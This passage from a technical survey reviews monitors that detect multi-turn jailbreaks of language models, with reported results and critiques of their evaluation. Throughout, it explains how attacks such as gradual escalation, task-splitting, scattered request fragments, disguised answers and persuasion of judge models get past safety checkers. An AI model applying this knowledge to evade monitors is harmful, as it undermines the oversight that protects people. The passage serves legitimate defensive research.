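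A decayed sum can accumulate weak signs of harmful intent across turns. At each turn it multiplies the old total by a factor λ and adds the new score s, so a steady score approaches a total of s/(1 − λ). For a steady score of 0.4, that limit is 0.8 when λ is 0.5 and 4 when λ is 0.9. With slow decay, any sufficiently long conversation on a sensitive subject will set off the alarm, while fast decay lets an attacker lower the total by chatting about something else. When λ is 0.5, four turns with no risk reduce the old total to a sixteenth.

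Subtracting a baseline is better founded, because it fits Bayes' rule: a lesson full of attack vocabulary should add nothing if innocent students use the same words. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply this idea in a trained detector. They convert each turn's risk to log-odds ℓₜ, subtract κ, the average for innocent conversations, and keep a running total that cannot fall below zero:

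Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ − κ)

Without this step, the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but the share of attacks caught also rose, from 88.7% to 93.8%. Choosing the innocent conversations is difficult. In the example, a baseline of 0.4, taken from security lessons, keeps the lesson at zero, while one of 0.1, taken from ordinary chat, makes the lesson look worse than the attack.

Corll proposes taking the highest turn score, adding up to 0.45 depending on the share of turns that look suspicious, and adding more for variety and escalation. With turns scored only by text patterns, this method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 innocent conversations. But if every turn of the security lesson matched a pattern, the lesson would score 0.85, exceeding the blocking threshold of 0.7. The patterns also caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the wording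 was innocuous.

No rule for combining turn scores can separate two conversations whose turns have the same scores, so the quality of the scores matters more than the choice of rule. In THRD, Tempest's attack success rate stayed below 2% when a maximum, a weighted sum or several other rules replaced the original formula, presumably because the scores come from a model that has read the whole history and already reflect most of the information across turns.

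Any score needs a threshold. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) chooses it from a calibration set of n attacks so that the system stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share the operator wants to stop. With 99 attacks and γ = 0.95, the system must stop at least 95. It is then guaranteed at least a 95% chance of stopping a new attack in time, provided the attack comes from the same mix as the calibration set. The guarantee covers attackers who adapt within a conversation, but it no longer applies if they change their methods after calibration. It also does not limit false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it.

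### Separate checks instead of one score

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, avoid adding up scores. A separate model makes up to four judgements at each turn, and any one of them can block the conversation:

- Intent: what would a full answer let the user do in the real world? A fictional or research setting makes no difference if the answer would provide the same capability.
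- Context: does the user claim a role or permission in order to unlock an answer? The check treats such claims as unverified. It blocks someone who poses as the model's developer but lets through a nurse who asks about a dose.
- Consistency: does the whole transcript show escalation, drift towards a forbidden aim, or a harmful task split into parts?
- Output: does the draft reply contain usable dangerous content?

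The first three run before the protected model answers. In the example, one "escalating" verdict would stop the attack, however many mild turns came before it. The lesson would go through if it passed every check.

With an 8-billion-parameter model making the judgements, the attack success rate fell from 30% to 2% on ActorAttack conversations, from 74% to 14% on human jailbreaks, and from 10% to 0% on Crescendo, which rarely succeeded against this model even without the defence. Over-refusal on XSTest was 8%. A reimplementation of THRD had attack success rates of 20% on ActorAttack and 40% on human jailbreaks, with 22% over-refusal.

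That comparison doesn't show that separate checks are better than a combined score. The remake left out THRD's reply check, which mattered a great deal in THRD's own tests. It also made risk decay with time, unlike the original formula. Guida and colleagues developed their instructions partly on the test conversations, and each multi-turn set had only 50 conversations.

When the checks were tested individually, removing the consistency check raised the ASR by no more than 2 percentage points on any set. Removing the output check raised it from 2% to 16% on ActorAttack and from 14% to 32% on the human jailbreaks. So the output check, which examines the draft, prevented most of the harm that would otherwise have got through, while the consistency check, which examines the course of the conversation, mainly stopped attacks earlier. The output check also caused most of the over-refusal.

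Using separate checks increases false alarms. If four checks each wrongly block 2% of innocent conversations, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 8%. Separate checks also fail to combine weak evidence. A conversation that is slightly suspicious in four ways passes if no single check flags it as dangerous, even though the four signs together might be strong evidence. Guida and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single prompts, so nobody knows how often the consistency check would mistake an increasingly detailed lesson for escalation.

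### Misleading an automated attacker

A defence can also interfere with the attack without inferring anything about intent. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the protected model's replies so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the judge that guides an automated attacker. The attacking program then stops too early or revises its messages in the wrong direction. Only the rewriting model needs training. Across five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues say the method is unlikely to work against prompts perfected on another model, and it may also fail against a person who can judge the replies for themselves.

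### When the conversation misleads the checker

BIID, THRD and Cognitive Firewall all rely on a language model to infer the hidden intent of conversations designed to mislead language models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models behaved safely in at least 95% of cases on average when a harmful request appeared word for word in their input, even when the input was long. Safety dropped sharply when they had to piece the same request together from scattered fragments. The paper tested models that answer requests rather than check them, but a checker has to make the same inference.

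A checker may also change its verdict when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine frontier models for verdicts, such as whether a text was safe or toxic, and then challenged them. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to it altered 2 to 9% of verdicts. Scripted objections over up to ten turns changed 25 to 71%, and a persuading model that adapted its arguments changed 62 to 91%. The changes were mostly for the worse. These rates overstate the danger to a hidden checker, since the researchers picked items on which models were likely to be uncertain and argued with the judge directly. An attacker normally can't argue directly with THRD's history check, but can still put persuasive text in the transcript that the check reads.

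Judges can also respond too little to context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety departed from their priors. Such a judge might withstand a cover story, but it might also ignore an earlier turn that makes an ordinary question dangerous or an alarming one innocent.

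Limiting what the checker reads offers some protection. BIID's second check reads the draft without the cover story that produced it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that less history made a reply look more harmful, which suggests that this isolation can help. But the check also loses the evidence in the earlier turns, including evidence that the user is innocent. Cognitive Firewall's consistency check keeps that evidence but reads everything the attacker has written. Guida and colleagues acknowledge that a single hidden instruction could reverse the results of all four of the firewall's checks, because one model runs them all, but they did not test this.

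The firewall stopped 18 of 20 attacks written with full knowledge of the checks. The two that succeeded each split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

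## Separate monitors that read the conversation

BIID, THRD and Cognitive Firewall use written instructions to get a general-purpose language model to judge the conversation. A company can instead train a separate monitor for this one task. Training takes examples and computing power, but the monitor can be far smaller than the model it protects.

Designers have to choose which parts of the conversation a monitor reads. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can act before the model replies, but it misses harm that first appears in a reply. Reading only the replies misses harm that depends on the question, because a reply such as "yes, the second one" can't be interpreted without it. Reading both takes more compute than reading either alone.

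Designers also have to decide whether the monitor keeps a memory between turns. A monitor without one could reread the whole conversation at each new message, but most neural networks used as monitors compare every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. A design that needs less computation stores a short numerical summary of the conversation and updates it at each turn.

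The remaining choice is whether the monitor reads text or activations. A monitor that reads text works with any model. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But developers have to train a new probe for each model, and it may miss the same harmful intent that the model misses. Karne's results suggest this risk, since softer wording lowered the model's internal harm signal as well as its refusal rate.

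### Judging a reply together with its question

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its monitors, the Constitutional Classifiers. It trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is forbidden. The rules in these tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are little evidence of how well the monitors would detect fraud, hacking or self-harm.

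*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, with neither reading what the other read. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input looked innocent until the model put the parts together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that no one could understand it without the question.

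Such tricks usually make the model less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. On a hard multiple-choice science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the output in the context of the input. It checks the prompt first, then reads the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, along with everything that came before. A disguised answer is much easier to recognise next to the request for the disguise, and a scattered request often becomes obvious once the model starts to reassemble it. This context should also help against multi-turn attacks, where a final reply may complete something that began several turns earlier. The researchers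 needed no special training for this, because they used their existing type of input classifier and gave it the replies too.

Red teamers tested the old system and the exchange classifier for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on most questions in a subject. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

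Two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries is a bit less than half the old rate. But at the old rate, that many queries would have produced only about four, so finding two could be partly luck. The two systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

The exchange classifier's task is also easier than recognising latent intent in general. Detailed instructions for a nerve agent are forbidden whoever asks, so the classifier can judge the material and mostly ignore the person. Reading the reply in context would be less conclusive for a dual-use question about network security.

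### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of a newer version of the exchange classifier. The small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the large one, which decides what to block.

Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3. If the small classifier reads 100 exchanges and passes 10 to the large one, the total is 100 + (10 × 3) = 130 units, compared with 300 if the large classifier read them all. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. With a newer underlying model and other engineering improvements, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4.

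The first stage can be trigger-happy because its false alarms only use up some computing. Its misses matter more, since the second stage never reads what the first lets through. The researchers therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks. (OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage looks for the subject, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.)

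In the bounty programme, which paid red teamers for successful attacks, participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but none produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results of a bounty programme therefore depend on its participants' skill and the time they put in, and a more determined group may do better.

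### How activation probes work

The researchers then replaced the first stage with an activation probe. At each token t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b, and pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of the model's activations at that token, from all its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability of harm, with 0 giving 50% and 3 giving about 95%. The weights serve the same purpose as the harm direction that earlier studies computed by subtracting averages, but they are learned through training.

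Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter open model. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe of this simple kind is jumpy, and one odd token could end an innocent reply. During training the researchers therefore averaged the totals over the latest 16 tokens:

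z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%. The high-scoring token alone would give almost 100%. In use, the probe keeps a running average in which older tokens count for less, because this requires storing only one number.

The other difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Imagine two exchanges with the same innocent beginning, only one of which turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers avoid this by weighting the error at each token:

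weight at t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens s in the exchange that have an averaged score. With τ = 1, the value they used, a token with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. But a high score anywhere in an innocent exchange incurs a large penalty, which is appropriate when one flag cuts off the reply.

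They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, all from people whose attempts were not in the training data. It missed 1.4% of attacks, only slightly more than a text classifier that needs much more compute, but it flagged more innocent scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

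### The final system

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The score for those is a weighted mix:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, but no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

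| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

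The reduction in computation is the most certain of these improvements. The evidence on vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are small and the researchers changed the questions and bounties between some of the tests. The flag rate is well below the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, but slightly above those of the two intermediate systems. The red teamers could use any approach, and the totals do not separate gradual escalation from other attacks, so they do not show how well the system handles multi-turn jailbreaks.

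### The burden of false alarms

Even if a monitor flags only 0.05% of exchanges, most of its flags could be wrong, because harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are harmful. The monitor would flag 500, so even if it caught all ten, only 2% of its flags would be correct. If it missed any, the share would be lower. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to flag only 20 exchanges in a million and still catch all ten. The figure of ten in a million is invented. The real rate is unknown, and by Bayes' rule the share of correct flags depends heavily on it.

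The burden on an ordinary user is small. Someone who has 1,000 exchanges a year, with an independent 0.05% risk of being flagged in each, has a 39% chance of at least one flag that year. In practice the risks are not independent, because the flags presumably fall mostly on chemists and biologists, as with Fable 5's fallback.

How much false positives matter depends on what happens after a flag. The probe in the final system flags 55,000 exchanges per million, of which at most ten are harmful in this example, but this hurts nobody because a flag only triggers a second check. Withholding one reply from each of 490 innocent people may be acceptable if it blocks help with a nerve agent, but closing their accounts on the same evidence would not be.

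A milder response to a flag is to warn the protected model, which can still answer if it judges the request to be innocent. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a system called STREAM. A small reasoning model reads the conversation and adds a warning to the user's latest message if it detects a likely malicious purpose.

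The training data are 2,177 attack conversations. Human annotators labelled every turn with a type of harm and a severity from 0 to 10, and a larger model then wrote reasoning to justify each label. The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, so some of their labels may depend on knowledge that no monitor has.

These are the attack success rates (ASR) for two protected models:

| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with STREAM | o4-mini | o4-mini with STREAM |
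|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 88% | 18% | 88% | 48% |
| ActorAttack | 62% | 14% | 66% | 30% |
| X-Teaming | 100% | 90% | 100% | 86% |

STREAM helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini against Crescendo. A drawback of warning the protected model instead of blocking is that the result depends on whether the model acts on the warning. STREAM also lowered GPT-4.1's score on a broad knowledge test from 91.3% to 87.2%, so some warnings probably appeared on harmless exam questions. Kuo and colleagues tested capability with exam questions and school mathematics, which don't show how the monitor treats an innocent conversation about poisons.

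### Detectors with a view of the whole conversation

Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect any kind of attack, but only within one group of subjects. Other researchers have built detectors for multi-turn attacks on any subject, and the design of the memory matters more in these detectors.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, June 2026) describes a monitor that reads the conversation at two levels. A small language model first turns each message separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network then compares the embeddings to find patterns such as escalation or a return to something the monitored model refused earlier. It can also look back at the individual words of any message.

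Reading 24 messages of 256 tokens separately takes about 1.6 million token comparisons in each layer of the network, while reading them as one text takes about 37.7 million. However, the detector keeps only the first 256 tokens of each message and the latest 24 messages, so it can miss evidence outside those limits.

The researchers tested it on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. They report F1, a score that combines recall (the share of jailbreaks caught) with precision (the share of flags that were right). A perfect detector scores 1.

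| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.9394 | 2.8% |
| Same, but averaging the message summaries | 75.6% | 92.1% | about 0.83 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.8691 | 5.8% |

The middle row is the most informative because both versions read the same messages with the same small language model and differ only in how they combine those messages. Averaging does much worse, as it did with risk scores. The comparison with Claude is less fair, because the detector was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations of a similar kind, while Claude was a general-purpose model doing an unfamiliar task.

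The 95.9% precision would be much lower in ordinary traffic, because 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were a jailbreak, only about 3% of flags would be correct at the same recall and false-positive rate. The false-positive rate on ordinary chat could be lower, though, because some of the innocent test conversations were written to resemble attacks. The detector also classifies each conversation as a whole, and a correct flag can still arrive after the damaging reply. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this problem.

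Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a running memory instead. Their detector turns each user message into an embedding and uses it to update a list of 2,048 numbers:

hₜ = (1 − gₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + gₜ × cₜ

The old memory is hₜ₋₁, and cₜ is a proposed replacement computed from it and the latest message. For each number in the memory, gₜ gives the fraction to replace, between 0 and 1. If gₜ stays at 0.1, about 35% of the original value is left after ten turns. This resembles the decayed sum of risk scores, but the network learns what to keep and for how long, and can vary this with each message. The final classifier uses both the memory and the latest message, so it can still catch an openly harmful request at the first turn.

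DeepContext scored an F1 of 0.84 on 210 jailbreaks and 800 innocent conversations. The best of nine other detectors, including commercial products from three cloud companies, scored 0.67. DeepContext takes 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with about 15 seconds for THRD, although the two ran on different hardware.

Reading more of the conversation didn't help the other detectors. Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.51 when it read the last five turns and 0.42 when it read everything. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Albrethsen and colleagues think that the innocent opening of an attack makes the suspicious part harder to detect.

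### Length as a false clue

A detector can score well without recognising harmful intent. The jailbreaks in DeepContext's test had a median of seven turns and the innocent conversations a median of four, so a program that only counted turns would have done better than chance. The contribution of this difference in length to DeepContext's score of 0.84 is unknown, but a study of another method shows how large the effect can be.

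In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) treat a conversation as a path through embedding space, with each message as a point. They measure how long the path is, how directly it moves, whether it loops back, and when it jumps suddenly. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tried to predict from these measurements which attacks would succeed.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.99 using the shape of the path. But every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Longer conversations make longer paths, so the classifier was mostly detecting the number of turns. Removing the turn count from its inputs made no difference, because the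 length of the path carried the same information.

Ozmen and Majumdar then cut every conversation to its first six turns, leaving out those that had ended sooner. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. At that level, only about 30% of the attacks the monitor flagged as successful had actually succeeded, compared with 22% of the whole sample. The monitor's AUROC was already 0.61 after two turns, whereas Llama Guard 4 was no better than chance after four.

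There may be a weak geometric sign that an attack will work. The study contained no innocent chats, though, so it doesn't show that geometry can distinguish them from attacks. A lesson that steadily deepens might follow much the same path. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend that other researchers report results with and without equal lengths, which would also be a useful check on DeepContext and the two-level detector.

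### Innocent conversations that are too easy

The choice of innocent conversations can mislead as badly as length. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, published in September, tested a detector that works with gradients. A gradient shows how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. The method, called GradSafe, pairs a prompt with an agreeable reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so the score is

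S(x) = cos(gradient for x, average gradient for known harmful prompts)

where x is the prompt and a cosine near 1 means that the two directions almost coincide. GradSafe was designed for single prompts. The researchers applied it to every run of one, two, three or more user messages in a conversation and kept the highest score.

With three-message runs, 537 jailbreaks written by people and 183 innocent conversations written by a language model, the AUROC was 0.98. Then they replaced the synthetic conversations with 2,000 real ones of about the same lengths as the attacks, and it fell to 0.76. The alarm threshold was an even bigger problem. The setting that flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. (A few of the real conversations contained jailbreak attempts, which the researchers left in on purpose, but nowhere near enough to explain the difference.)

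The synthetic conversations were short, polished exchanges about topics such as cooking and travel. Real users argue, role-play, paste in technical instructions and ask about upsetting subjects. A monitor exposed only to the synthetic conversations will flag real ones as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring their flag rate on a month of real traffic.

On one model, GradSafe's AUROC fell from 0.81 when it read one message at a time to 0.74 when it read all the user's messages together, probably because innocent messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, reading all the messages together worked better, but no setting scored above 0.59. GradSafe's signal in dialogue is therefore weak on the first model and barely present on Qwen2.5-7B.

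### Attacks unlike the training data

Even a detector that passes these checks may only recognise attacks that resemble its training examples. Hu, Salih and colleagues removed test conversations that shared a first or last user message, or any run of opening or closing messages, with the training set, so memorised text cannot explain their detector's F1 of 0.94. But both sets contain the same kinds of synthetic attack, such as long escalations and a single harmful message inside an innocent chat, so the score measures how well the detector handles new examples of familiar methods.

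Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on a different family of attacks, using 149 successful Crescendo conversations that were not designed to evade it. Its AUROC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with runs of three, which means that with runs of three it tended to score the attacks as less harmful than ordinary chat. The user messages were neutral and rather formal, and the harmful content was in the replies, which GradSafe didn't read.

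A method from control theory has had the most revealing tests of this kind. Engineers use barrier functions to keep a machine such as a robot inside a safe region. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the idea to conversations. A small network keeps a state xₜ, which it updates from the embedding uₜ of each user message:

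xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ)

A second network estimates how likely the next reply is to be unsafe, and compares this with the most likely safe outcome:

h(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating)

The system blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. The barrier function is the highest value that h + η could take over all the messages the user might plausibly send next. If it is below zero, none of those messages can draw out a harmful reply, and if it stays below zero at every turn, the conversation can never become unsafe.

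That mathematical guarantee applies to the network's model of conversations, which real conversations may not follow. Because nobody can list every plausible message, the filter in practice checks only the one that arrives. The filter cut ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%, but Crescendo still succeeded 26% of the time, down from 56.5%.

The results are sensitive to the margin η. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%, but it also cut the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked many of the questions. Evidently, many harmless questions score within 0.001 of the boundary.

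Hu, Robey and Liu also trained a version of their filter without examples of ActorAttack or another attack, Opposite-day. On Llama-3-8B, this version reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 42.5% to 17.5% and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15%. The filter can therefore work against at least some attacks it wasn't trained on.

The August *TRACE* study gave the barrier filter a wider test. It also tested Llama Guard 3, adapted to read several turns. Both protected Llama-3.1-8B:

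| Attack | No defence | Barrier filter | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 70.0% |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 36.5% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 49.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 25.8% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% | 94.2% |

The barrier filter was excellent against two attacks but nearly useless against three. Whether the filter had seen an attack in training doesn't explain the difference. Its developers trained it on Crescendo, which still succeeded 60% of the time here, while ICON, which is newer than the training data, almost always failed. ICON's forged documents may have embeddings that are easy to tell apart from those of ordinary messages.

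The two monitors also fail on different attacks. Llama Guard 3 stopped most Foot-in-the-Door attempts but let ICON through, while the barrier filter did the opposite. Running both would probably catch more attacks than either alone, as combining Anthropic's probe and text classifier did, but it would also raise more false alarms. It would hardly help against X-Teaming or Chain-of-Attacks, which got past both monitors nearly every time. X-Teaming, which also got past STREAM, can revise its plan when an attempt fails, so blocking one route may only lead it to try another.

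## Choosing the turn at which to intervene

A monitor can identify an attack correctly but too late to prevent harm. Suppose the reply at turn 6 supplies the last thing an attacker needs, and the monitor flags the conversation at turn 7. Blocking the conversation at turn 2 would have prevented the harm, but at that stage the attacker may look exactly like a student asking two innocent questions.

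Blocking an attacker early doesn't in itself hurt innocent users, but whatever triggered the monitor at turn 2 probably also occurs in innocent conversations, and those users lose the rest of their session. When researchers calculate recall and F1 over whole conversations, a flag at turn 2 counts the same as one at turn 6 or 7.

### The closure point

Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate to choose the turn as well as the verdict. They published it in May 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its target is the closure point, the earliest turn at which the reply would complete what the user needs to do harm:

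t* = min { t : Suff(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ, r̃ₜ, g) = 1 }

Here g is the harmful goal, Hₜ₋₁ is the history, qₜ is the user's new message and r̃ₜ is the candidate reply, which the model has written but the user has not yet received. Suff equals 1 if the history, new message and candidate reply together contain enough for a capable person to achieve g. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite.

In the team's three-turn example, a user asks how to build a login portal, then how to connect it to a cryptocurrency wallet, and then how to record the credentials that pass through it. Web developers routinely ask the first two questions. Answering the third would complete a site for stealing from visitors, so turn 3 is the closure point.

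TurnGate reads the candidate reply because the question alone doesn't show whether a block is needed. If the model answers the third question with general advice about security, the user still lacks the missing piece and a block would achieve nothing. But if the reply contains the details, this is the last chance to keep them from the user. A monitor that reads only the questions has to predict which reply the model will give. Checking the reply adds delay, since a product that normally displays text as the model writes it would have to hold the reply back until the check is finished.

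The definition depends on g, which the monitor doesn't have access to. If a thief and a student have identical conversations, only the thief's has a closure point, so no monitor could be correct every time.

### Attacks that branch, and innocent conversations to match

To train such a monitor, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with the closure point marked. They created the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) with an existing attack program, which works as follows:

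1. The program proposes several possible next questions, each harmless in appearance.
2. The model under attack answers them.
3. A judge that knows the goal checks whether the conversation now contains enough to achieve it.
4. If it does, the program stops and records that turn as the closure point. If an answer was a refusal or of no use, the program goes back to an earlier turn and tries another branch.

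The researchers started from 400 harmful goals, half in chemistry and half in cybersecurity, and collected 20 successful conversations for each, 8,000 in all. Another 8,000 conversations start from innocent requests that use the same technical vocabulary, so a monitor that reacts to alarming words will block many of them. The program that conducted the harmful conversations also conducts these, asking follow-up questions until it has a full answer. The training and test sets have no goals in common.

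Every harmful conversation in MTID ends at its closure point. A monitor that hasn't blocked by then has missed the attack, so the dataset has no separate category for late flags.

### Training on the cost of each mistake

TurnGate is a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers "pass" or "block" at every turn. Its reward depends on when it does so:

| | Before closure | At closure | In an innocent conversation |
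|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Penalty | Reward |
| Block | Penalty, smaller near closure | Reward | Penalty |

The penalty for an early block is c × (1 − φ), where c is a constant and φ measures how close the block came to the closure point. One version uses φ = t/t*, where t is the turn of the block and t* is the turn of closure. If closure is at turn 5, the penalty is 80% of c for a block at turn 1 and 20% of c for a block at turn 4.

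In the first stage of training, the model learns from individual turns labelled with the correct action, and turns with larger rewards or penalties count for more. The second stage is reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations. It passes some of the credit or blame for later turns back to earlier decisions, because a block at turn 2, for example, prevents turns 3 to 5 from happening.

### How well TurnGate chose its turn

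These are the main results on the MTID test set. All figures except those in the first column are shares of the harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Innocent conversations left alone | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
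| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate, first stage only | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Labels for individual turns help. With only one label per conversation, the same small model caught more attacks, but mostly by blocking early, and it also blocked 39% of the innocent conversations.

TurnGate is better at stopping attacks than at timing the block. The second stage of training reduced misses by about 20 percentage points, but only 7 of those points came from blocks at the closure point, and the other 13 came from early blocks. Judging by the published averages, TurnGate's early blocks came about two turns too soon, when the conversation was a little less than halfway to closure.

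Shen and colleagues describe TurnGate's over-refusal as low, but it blocked 16.6% of the innocent conversations. The innocent conversations were deliberately difficult. One discussed the sociology of drug trafficking, and TurnGate allowed it while three other monitors interrupted it at three different turns. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower, but the researchers didn't measure it.

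The results also do not show how much TurnGate gains from reading the reply, because every trained monitor in the comparison read it. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the replies than when a different prompt gave it only the user's messages, although it also blocked fewer innocent users. The argument for reading the reply is sound, but a monitor evidently needs training to make good use of it.

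In a harder test, the attack program attacked the model and TurnGate together, and could retreat and try a different route after each block. The attack success rate (ASR) was 26% after one round of five attempts. After five rounds it was just under 68%, compared with about 77% for a prompted monitor that infers the user's intention. TurnGate had the lowest ASR at every budget, but a persistent attacker still usually succeeded. A service that limited the number of blocked attempts per user would do better than this, if it could tell that the attempts came from one person.

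TurnGate also lost much of its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8%. On chemistry attacks, the version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% and the one trained on chemistry missed 11.8%. Against goals from three other test sets, the full version lowered the ASR in 10 of 12 categories. Malware and hacking was one of the two categories that did not improve, even though half of the full version's training data concerned cybersecurity.

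### Requests split into steps for an agent

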